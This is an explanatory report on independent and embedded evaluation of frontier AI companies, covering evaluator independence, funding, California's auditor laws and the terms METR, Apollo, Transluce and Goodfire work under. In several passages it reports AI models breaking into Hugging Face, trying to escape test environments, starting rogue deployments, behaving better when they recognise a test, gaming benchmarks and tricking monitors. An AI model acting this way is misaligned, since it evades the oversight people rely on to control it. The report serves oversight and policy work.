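If the developer chooses what to test, even an honest evaluation can mislead people. For example, the developer might have the evaluator test only the public version of an agent while its own staff use one with fewer restrictions. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. In this example, the claim wouldn't match the test if the developer cited the result as evidence that its agents are safe in general.

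If the developer controls the methods, an evaluation can miss a problem even when it addresses the right question. If the developer paid for only 20 runs, an agent with a true violation rate of 6% would have a 29% chance of committing no violations (0.94^20). A developer that saw the test in advance could also train the agent to pass it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' results are hard to trust fully when the evaluators lack privacy of their own.

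Developers that control publication can distort the overall record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments and find serious problems in four. If developers block two of those four, the public sees problems in two of eight, or 25% instead of 40%.

Finally, a developer might retaliate by suing the evaluator, closing its accounts or refusing to work with it again. The threat alone could lead an evaluator to skip the tests most likely to embarrass the developer. This is especially hard to detect because reports rarely list the tests the evaluator skipped.

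### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026, makes the most detailed public demands for independence. The signatories welcome AI companies' calls for embedded evaluation, linking to posts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella. They want every frontier AI company to let evaluators assess its models, any serious incidents, and its training, deployment and oversight practices. They set five minimum conditions, which an outsider could only partly verify.

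| Condition | What the signatories want | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators have full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Developers don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. | Ownership and board seats, mostly. Editorial control and payment terms, only if the contract is public. |
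| Differing viewpoints | Developers embed several organisations with expertise in different risks. Evaluators can say where they disagree with one another or with company staff. | The number of evaluators and their specialities, but not disagreements that nobody publishes. |
| Transparency | Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions follow a time-limited process and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. | What the evaluator published and when. Only someone who has seen the original can judge a redaction. |
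| Protection from retaliation | Evaluators have reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering finding. | Lawsuits, but usually not the reason a developer didn't renew a contract. |
| Access | Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, and can talk to staff one-on-one. Developers may withhold sensitive data about customers and other third parties. | Very little without the evaluator's own account, and evaluators may not know what they weren't shown. |

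Publishing the contracts would help most in verifying these conditions, since it would show who controls publication and what the payment depends on. Even then, people could argue about what counts as "significant" business or "reasonable" protection. The signatories acknowledge that their list is incomplete and want such conditions standardised and enforced. They point to AEF-1, a standard set of terms, as a start, and link to early uses by METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

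More than 100 people had signed at publication, and Lost Coast Outpost put the number above 200 in early October. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Arvind Narayanan also signed, as did the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI, Vals AI and other organisations that test AI, which stand to gain work if companies adopt the proposal. But many of the academics don't have this interest, and several conditions would restrict the evaluators' business. Everyone signed in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers.

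### Who should pay

The letter doesn't object to developers paying evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. The advantage of developers paying is that the companies creating the risk also pay to test for it. But even if no evaluator ever softened a finding, a developer could still hire the one with the least demanding standards.

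An evaluator that takes no payment from a developer can still depend on it. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that the organisation had never accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. METR nevertheless used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI to investigate the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The credits paid for a model from the same family as those under investigation, so METR relied on OpenAI for both the evidence and the tool for analysing it.

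Philanthropic funding weakens an evaluator's link to developers, but donors have their own views about which risks deserve attention. An evaluator that depends on donors worried about catastrophe may be reluctant to report that a danger looks small. Grants are also limited in size and length. When Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for evaluation work in 2025, it expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million, lasting six months to two years. At list prices, the OpenAI investigation would have used up two of the smallest grants.

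A government doesn't need a developer's repeat business and can make testing compulsory. It may also have secret information about threats, which private evaluators lack. But its officials may want a national company to succeed, or want a test finished before an election. A dispute over the United Nations' scientific panel on AI illustrates the problem. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* points out that member states appoint the panel's members and that the panel doesn't control the political calendar its reports follow. The article therefore treats independence from states and independence from industry as separate requirements.

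A pooled levy would have every large developer pay into a common fund by a fixed formula, and a separate body would choose the evaluators. A developer then couldn't reduce an evaluator's income by dropping it after a bad report. But whoever ran the fund would become the natural target for lobbying, and the levy wouldn't give evaluators access to developers' systems.

California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed ballot initiative with some of these features. A state commission would certify independent evaluators, and fees and annual assessments would fund the commission rather than the evaluations. For compulsory testing, a levy still looks like the best of the four options, because only a levy makes developers pay without letting them choose who gets the money. No AI evaluator described here has worked under a levy yet.

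### One evaluator's published policy

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety and does paid work for AI developers, limits its financial dependence on them. Its consulting policy, published in *We are committed to transparency*, allows no more than 10% of its annual revenue to come from for-profit AI developers or charities acting on their behalf. It charges them market rates where practical, to avoid subsidising them with donors' money.

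With a 10% cap on income from developers, FAR.AI would need at least $3.6 million of other income in a year to accept a $400,000 contract. The cap means that FAR.AI could survive losing any one developer, but also that it can't grow by selling more tests. Transluce, by contrast, plans to grow its earned revenue, about 20% of its funding, into a sustainable business, according to its fundraising page, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*. Donations would help it put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflict with it.

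FAR.AI also reserves the right to publish insights that don't reveal confidential information, and has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may delay publication to prevent harm, for instance until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competition. It promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for developers.

The policy is weaker on unreleased models. FAR.AI may sign non-disclosure agreements, and says these often prevent it from commenting publicly on its tests of unreleased models. It refuses only agreements that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available models. This falls short of the publication rights in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, signed. The policy covers consulting in general and the letter covers embedded evaluation, so the two don't strictly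 conflict. But an organisation can be financially independent of a developer and still be unable to warn the public before a release.

Outsiders can check some of this. FAR.AI publishes its tax filings for 2022 to 2024, which should show how much it earns and spends. But outsiders would need to see a contract to confirm that it let FAR.AI keep its publication rights.

### Safe harbours for outside researchers

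Many researchers test AI systems without a contract. A student who tries to get a public chatbot to reveal private data may be breaking the company's terms of service, and the company could close the student's account or sue. A safe harbour is a commitment not to punish research done in good faith and within agreed rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. It can be legal, which protects researchers from lawsuits, or technical, which protects them from losing access.

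In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a workshop on third-party evaluation. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the speakers broadly agreed that evaluators needed more of both protections. Software security already had legal protections, procedures for reporting flaws and rewards for finding them, but AI had no equivalent.

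Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that a researcher who finds a flaw in a model may not know whom to tell, because the flaw affects every company that builds on the model as well as the developer. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face proposed a system of coordinated disclosure, including a process for deciding disputed cases. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that companies had no clear framework for judging which evaluators were trustworthy and on what subjects. A safe harbour needs some way to judge this, since a company won't want to protect a criminal who claims to be doing research.

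The letter of September 2026 renews the demand for protection from lawsuits, but only for embedded evaluators, who can negotiate terms before they start. California's two new laws on AI auditors don't stop a developer from suing outside researchers or closing their accounts, though one protects an auditor's employees if they report the auditor's misconduct. Under these laws, researchers without a contract still depend on the developer's goodwill. That is unfortunate, because they have less reason to soften a finding when they have no contract to lose.

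### What the law requires

California's first law on frontier AI, SB 53 of 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the approach, which began with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar legal frameworks.

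Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws in September 2026 about those who check AI systems. The first requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant is free of the developer's control and manages conflicts of interest. A designated organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the results. Each year it must report any funding changes relevant to its independence. It can redact these reports, but must generally describe and justify what it removed.

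The law doesn't require developers to hire such an organisation. An early draft would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over harm if an approved body had certified the model. A later draft would have had courts presume that such a developer took reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Developers therefore have less reason to seek an audit than they would have had under those drafts, but also less reason to look for an auditor who will approve anything.

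The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars auditors from evaluating their own work and from seeking a job with the company during the audit. They also may not audit work for which they had material responsibility as the company's employee in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that rule, so an auditor who writes a favourable report can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

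The auditor must give the company a report that lists any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. The report would be useful to the public, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The law doesn't require audits either. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an earlier draft, describes the bill as preparation in case a future law requires audits.

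That law may come soon. On 18 November 2026, Newsom recommended making independent testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names four outside experts who advised on the recommendations, including the Stanford professor Rob Reich, who had also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. Newsom leaves office in January, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In a Carnegie survey cited by Lost Coast Outpost, about three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, though such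 a statement doesn't oblige any company to accept one.

### The case against relying on outside evaluators

A company choosing an agent may learn little from an outsider's test. Wang (2026), in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, presents in-house evaluation as the new competitive advantage. An insurer, for example, could try an agent on last year's claims, using its own forms and definition of a costly mistake. This is a good argument for customers to run their own tests, but it doesn't apply to developers' safety claims, because the people at risk usually aren't the customers and can't run tests themselves.

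Critics also doubt that anyone can yet tell a good auditor from a bad one. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the registry bill "premature" because the field lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing. She warned that uneven audits would cause distrust. The final law partly reflects this concern, since it requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where appropriate ones exist. But standards tend to develop through practice, so waiting for complete ones could delay audits indefinitely.

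Cost and expertise are harder problems. The $400,000 in credits covered a single investigation and excluded salaries. If a law required tests at every stage of every large model's development, the total would be much higher. Developers could afford it, but finding or training enough people to do the work would take time. Barnes says the safety arguments METR assesses depend increasingly on details of how developers train their models. METR therefore needs staff who might otherwise work for those developers, and competes with them on pay.

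The small pool of experts also makes strict separation difficult. *Trust but Verify* lists 13 authors, one of whom has since moved to Anthropic, and five advisers, one of whom now works at OpenAI. Neither move suggests that the report is biased, but a rule that excluded everyone with such ties would exclude much of the available expertise. If compulsory testing grew faster than the supply of experts, it would probably produce many shallow audits, which can give false reassurance.

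Security is the strongest objection to deep access, because each outsider who can reach a developer's weights or internal systems is another person a thief could target. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* reports that this concern makes many developers hesitant to grant such access. The concern is legitimate, but a developer could also use it as an excuse to hide a bad result, and an outsider who sees only the refusal can't tell which is the real reason.

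## How an embedded evaluation is designed

Letting outsiders into a developer's internal systems creates security risks, so the case for it depends on what they could learn only there. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final checkpoint, the version of a model produced at the end of training, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees.

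Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has since announced a pilot with OpenAI. Some of the three parts of Apollo's argument may only support giving outsiders earlier or deeper access than they get now.

### What tests of a finished model miss

Developers use their models internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor, and a test of the released version would come too late to prevent this. But that is mainly a reason to test earlier, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer unfinished versions of a model through an API, just as it does with finished ones. An API test can't show what the model did during internal use, although logs would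 show some of it. In January, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reported that outside evaluators often got limited access to models, limited information and little time. A developer could improve all three without letting evaluators into its offices.

Apollo also points to risks that depend on a company's practices, such as its monitoring. Employee-like access matters most for these risks. A company can describe its practices in a document or answer a questionnaire, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did for METR, but an outsider can't tell whether the description matches the systems that are running. The company could build a replica of these systems for remote testing, but Charnock and colleagues expect it to fall behind because the originals change so often. During its pilot at Anthropic, METR found a monitoring flaw that it called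 "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

Apollo's remaining point is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than usual. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned this in its reasoning rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can also learn to stop writing such thoughts down, so the final version may show no trace of behaviour that was visible halfway through training. An evaluator therefore needs access to earlier versions of the model, its full reasoning and perhaps its internal activity. A developer could provide most of this deeper access remotely.

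Apollo Research has separately proposed "training-run assessments", where the same division applies. They would cover intermediate checkpoints, which a developer can share through an API, and how the developer responded to warning signs, which is hard to establish without talking to staff.

Apollo's word "necessary" is therefore justified for checking a company's practices but too strong for testing its models. Tests of an earlier checkpoint might have revealed that OpenAI's model would try to break out of its test environment, but not that the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running during the cybersecurity tests involved. An embedded evaluator could have discovered this, but only by looking at that part of the system.

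### GovAI's seven design questions

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, sets out seven design questions for such an evaluation and recommends an answer to each. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published the paper on 21 September 2026. Anka Reuel co-wrote both this paper and the October report on agent evaluation.

| Question | Options | Authors' choice | Main cost |
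|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: what do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment; other areas, such as protection of model weights | The first three areas at a minimum | Exposes sensitive systems and requires scarce expertise |
| Information: how do they gather it? | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work | Takes up staff time and reveals more trade secrets |
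| Duration: how long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they have enough evidence; continuously | Continuously | Ties up evaluators permanently and may make them too close to staff |
| Timing: when do separate reviews happen? | When the developer agrees; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | On a schedule and after major events, if continuous review isn't yet feasible | Leaves gaps and gives developers time to prepare |
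| Terms: what does the contract cover? | Access; security; independence; legal protection | All four, agreed in advance | Makes contracts slower and harder to negotiate |
| Disclosure: what does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review happened; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter | May reveal weaknesses and put companies off |
| Escalation: who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | The senior employee, then the board, with government as a later addition | Adds legal risk and depends on the board's willingness to act |

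Evaluators can check the three sources of information against one another. For example, they can read a company's report on its monitors, ask the engineers where they think the gaps are, and test the monitors directly. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant requests for relevant information by default and explain any refusal. Employees may tell an evaluator things they haven't told their managers, but some may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluator can't see.

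The authors prefer continuous assessment because findings go out of date quickly. A company might change its monitoring or give its agents new permissions the week after a review ends. Evaluators on a fixed visit can also run out of time, as METR and Redwood Research would have at OpenAI if they had kept to the two days originally planned. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and that the banking regulator keeps a permanent presence at the largest banks. These precedents show that the arrangement is practical, but those inspectors have legal powers that AI evaluators still mostly lack.

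Scheduled reviews are second best because the developer can tidy up beforehand. Reviews by mutual agreement are worse, since a company may agree to them mainly when it expects good results. Unannounced visits would solve both problems, but a company can't easily vet visitors and arrange secure access without notice. A permanent evaluator would provide some of the same surprise, because staff wouldn't know what the evaluator would look at next.

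The paper adopts the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on independence and adds a contractual safe harbour for tests within the agreed scope. It also takes companies' legal worries seriously. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach, and an evaluator's findings could end up in court in the same way. While assessments remain voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on a risk that its less open competitors avoid.

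The paper also considers letting a company withdraw before findings are published, which might attract reluctant developers. If one did withdraw, the public would learn only that a review had taken place. The authors ultimately want guarantees that developers can't block publication. They are right to want this, because companies would be most likely to withdraw after the worst findings. They would let developers redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and evaluators would state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response and give reasons for any recommendation it rejected.

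Escalation is the weakest part of the design. A senior safety employee may lack the authority to delay a profitable model, and a board may not want to delay it. Charnock and colleagues would eventually like evaluators to take serious unresolved problems to a government body, but they concede that companies may not accept this while they can refuse the whole assessment.

### What evaluators would examine first

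The three priority areas all concern the developer's internal use of AI. The authors chose them because recent incidents exposed failures in them, because evaluators could start work on them soon, and because outsiders can't examine them properly without the kind of access employees have.

Internal monitoring is the easiest area to evaluate. Evaluators would check how much agent activity the monitors cover, how reliably they detect harmful behaviour, and whether anyone reviews their warnings in time. Running the best monitor on everything is expensive, so developers tend to use cheap monitors widely and save better ones for activity they consider risky. Evaluators therefore also need to check how developers decide what is risky. Accuracy depends on what information a monitor has access to. METR found that monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average with access to an agent's reasoning,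 and 52% without it. The review stage has had less scrutiny, and Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't extensively evaluated the summaries and human reviews that follow a warning.

Security controls and permissions limit the damage if monitoring fails. They determine which systems an agent can reach, what it may do there and how much computing power it can use. Anthropic, for example, reports that it isolates only some of its internal agents. An evaluator could ask whether the others have access that justifies isolating them too, and whether staff follow the company's rules. Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial of this kind of assessment when they wrote the paper, and developers may hesitate to show outsiders exactly how their defences work.

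Alignment is the hardest area to evaluate. Evaluators would look for training tasks that reward bad behaviour, study models at several points during training and watch how they behave in use. They would also judge whether current methods will work on stronger models, partly by asking staff whether they expect those methods to keep working over the next three, six and twelve months. Standard tests may not be enough, since Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in an experimental model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. The work could require the expertise of a senior alignment researcher, and the answer would still be partly a forecast.

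### From a safety claim to a public verdict

GovAI's design specifies what evaluators can see and whom they tell, but not how they should reach a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly on the results. The proposal covers scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developers to pursue goals they didn't intend.

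Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) followed a day later with four claims that a developer should be able to make:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring would detect reasoning about subversion.

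A claim-based assessment starts with a claim precise enough to test, such as "we monitor every internal agent run" rather than "we take monitoring seriously." The evaluator works out what evidence would contradict the claim, looks for it, and publishes a verdict along with the evidence and any limits on the search. OpenAI similarly recommends that evaluation reports in general state the claim under test and the evidence that the result is valid.

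Apollo's four claims need different evidence. One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim that a model never attempted subversion, but no number of harmless logs could prove it. That claim also depends on the claim about detection, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them. Evaluators could test detection by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the monitors flag, although planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones. The claim about strong tests is the vaguest, since people can disagree about which tests are strong.

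### Checking whether a company monitors every run

A hypothetical company claims to monitor every run by its internal agents, which made 2 million runs last month. An evaluator gets a complete list of the runs, draws 300 at random and finds that the company monitored all 300.

If a share p of all runs were unmonitored, the chance of drawing 300 runs without finding one would be

(1 − p)^300

This probability equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%. If more than 1% of runs were unmonitored, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be below 5%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the unmonitored share. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.

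The result is good evidence that monitoring is widespread, but it doesn't establish that the company monitors every run. The 1% bound allows for up to 20,000 unmonitored runs out of 2 million. If 2,000 runs were unmonitored, the evaluator would have had a 74% chance of missing them all. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000 runs, all of them monitored.

The calculation is invalid if the company picks the sample. It could hand over 300 monitored runs even if it had monitored only half of all runs, so a clean sample would not be evidence about p. This could happen without dishonesty if staff chose the runs that were easiest to retrieve, which might well be the ones the monitoring system had recorded.

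An incomplete list causes a similar problem even when the evaluator draws the sample. Suppose the list omits 5% of runs because one team keeps separate records. The 1% bound then applies only to the other 95%. If none of the missing runs were monitored, the unmonitored share could be as high as 5.95%. If nobody knows how many runs are missing, there is no bound. The worst case is a list generated by the monitoring system, which would contain only monitored runs, so every sample would be clean however poor the coverage was.

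OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored, but its reasoning monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues use the case to show that monitoring can cover one category of activity well and still have a serious gap in another.

The example also helps show why employee-like access is useful. An outsider could sample from the list at random but would have to trust the list itself. An evaluator inside the company could compare it with records kept for another purpose, such as those of computing power, which every run uses. METR has found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track computing use, so the comparison won't work equally well everywhere.

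Even with a complete list of runs, a sample can miss a problem in a small but important group. If 2% of runs can reach sensitive systems, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. Even if all six were monitored, up to 39% of that group could still be unmonitored. The evaluator should therefore draw a separate sample of 300 from the sensitive runs.

None of this shows that the monitors work. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) divides Apollo's claim about monitoring into six claims, which separate coverage from whether the monitors would detect a rogue agent and whether they can be trusted. Its coverage claim is about all the contexts in which a company uses agents, not individual runs. This may be easier to check, because a company might have only a few dozen such contexts and an evaluator could examine every one. A careful verdict on the invented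 company would give the sample size and the 1% bound, explain how the evaluator checked the list, and make no claim about detection.

### Is access evidence?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states an objection in its title and asks how to ensure that the promised access produces useful results. The invented example supports the objection, since an evaluator with a desk, a company laptop and friendly colleagues could still learn nothing about coverage from a sample the company had picked. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, advises readers of safety evaluations, much as Stanford HAI does, to ask what the testers measured and which claims it supports. Knowing how much access the testers had doesn't answer either question. Access still matters, because an evaluator without it couldn't have checked the list, but the objection is a reason to judge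 embedded evaluations by their published evidence instead of by the agreements that set them up.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a harder problem for Apollo's design. She says that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on alignment benchmarks only because it learned in training to game them. She worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature.

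Her criticism applies to some claims more than others. Evaluators can already check a claim about monitoring coverage, because that only requires counting. A claim that a model has no tendency to subvert its developers depends on tests that nobody yet knows how to validate, so a verdict of "verified" would suggest more certainty than those tests can support. Apollo's lists partly address the lack of standard claims, and they make it harder for a company to volunteer only claims it can easily meet. Evaluators would still need time for open-ended investigation, because a list covers only the dangers its writers have thought of.

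Whether embedding improves security depends on the alternative. Remote access to a model's internals means sending credentials over the internet, which exposes them to theft. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who work on company devices in company offices can see more with less risk. This is convincing when the alternative is equally deep remote access, but embedding clearly exposes more than an ordinary API test, including things that evaluators overhear or come across by accident. Vetting, activity logs and limits on what leaves the building reduce the danger. But a developer that controls an evaluator's notes or decides which rooms they may enter can also influence what they find.

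Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may come to share their assumptions or hesitate to embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, placing restrictions on their taking jobs at companies they assessed, and having their colleagues outside the company review their findings. But evaluators need time to understand a company's systems, which is one of the main reasons for continuous assessment, and rotation would limit that time. Outside review looks like the better safeguard because it lets evaluators stay and use what they have learned, although the reviewers would see only the evidence the embedded team chose to collect.

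Even an honest evaluation can give false reassurance if the public hears that independent experts are inside a company and assumes they have approved what it does. Charnock and colleagues see this danger in announcements of completed reviews that omit the findings. The word "embedded" can mislead in the same way when it covers different levels of access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's first agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive promised. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI at least lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits it worked under, so readers can find out what it could not examine.

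## What embedded evaluators have done so far

Outside evaluators were working inside AI companies months before GovAI and Apollo Research published their designs. By early December 2026, nearly all the published findings came from METR, and the most detailed ones concerned Anthropic.

### From a pilot to public promises

METR's first large project was a study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in early 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used them. METR investigated whether agents could start a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents keeps running without people's knowledge. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one, according to METR's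 *Progress Report* (2026).

METR also placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to attack the company's monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he found that agents had broad permissions, some cloud jobs ran outside the monitoring, and an agent could easily trick the monitors. He also found that the models were "comically bad" at key parts of an attack, so they couldn't yet do meaningful damage. METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report on the exercise and let only some of METR's own staff read a redacted version. METR published more detail in May, and Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses.

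The company leaders made their promises in September, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. In an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei wanted every frontier company to make the same commitment, but said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee level" access on 12 September.

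Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the Accord's signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That commitment is easier to satisfy because a company could do so without letting anyone into its offices. When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge, as Mowshowitz points out.

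Other large developers have worked with evaluators more loosely. Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report, and METR also names Amazon as a partner in earlier pilots. xAI has given METR access to models and free tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to CAISI's pre-release tests. None of this involves a resident team of outsiders. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have publicly called for embedded evaluation, but their statements don't commit their companies to it or specify what an evaluator would be allowed to see.

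### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving six METR staff employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
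| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Its own assessments. Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in preset categories. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. |
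| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, logs and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's general rules on redaction and delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models, their full reasoning, selected tests and many old logs | One report, covering released models only |
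| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its researchers work at OpenAI with Goodfire's own software | Some findings as the work goes on, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer than OpenAI's arrangements to what the two chief executives promised. METR can examine Anthropic's practices in general, while each of OpenAI's evaluators works on an agreed set of questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

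The restriction on unreleased models is the most serious weakness in Transluce's terms. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results, even though risks from internal use were the main reason for embedding evaluators. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is a safeguard if the committee is willing to overrule the company's managers, but outsiders can't tell from the agreement whether it is.

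Apollo Research faces a different restriction. It can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or records showing the gap. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it weakens one of the main advantages of embedding evaluators, which is that they can talk to employees.

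Anthropic's redaction categories include customers' data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an evaluator learns inside the company. OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. Transluce and Apollo may both explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

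Transluce, like METR, isn't taking payment, though OpenAI is covering its computing costs and providing equipment and a workspace. Goodfire's role looks less like oversight. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is designed mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so it shouldn't count for much as an outside check.

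Anthropic also uses the word "embedded" for more than one level of access. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. These other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

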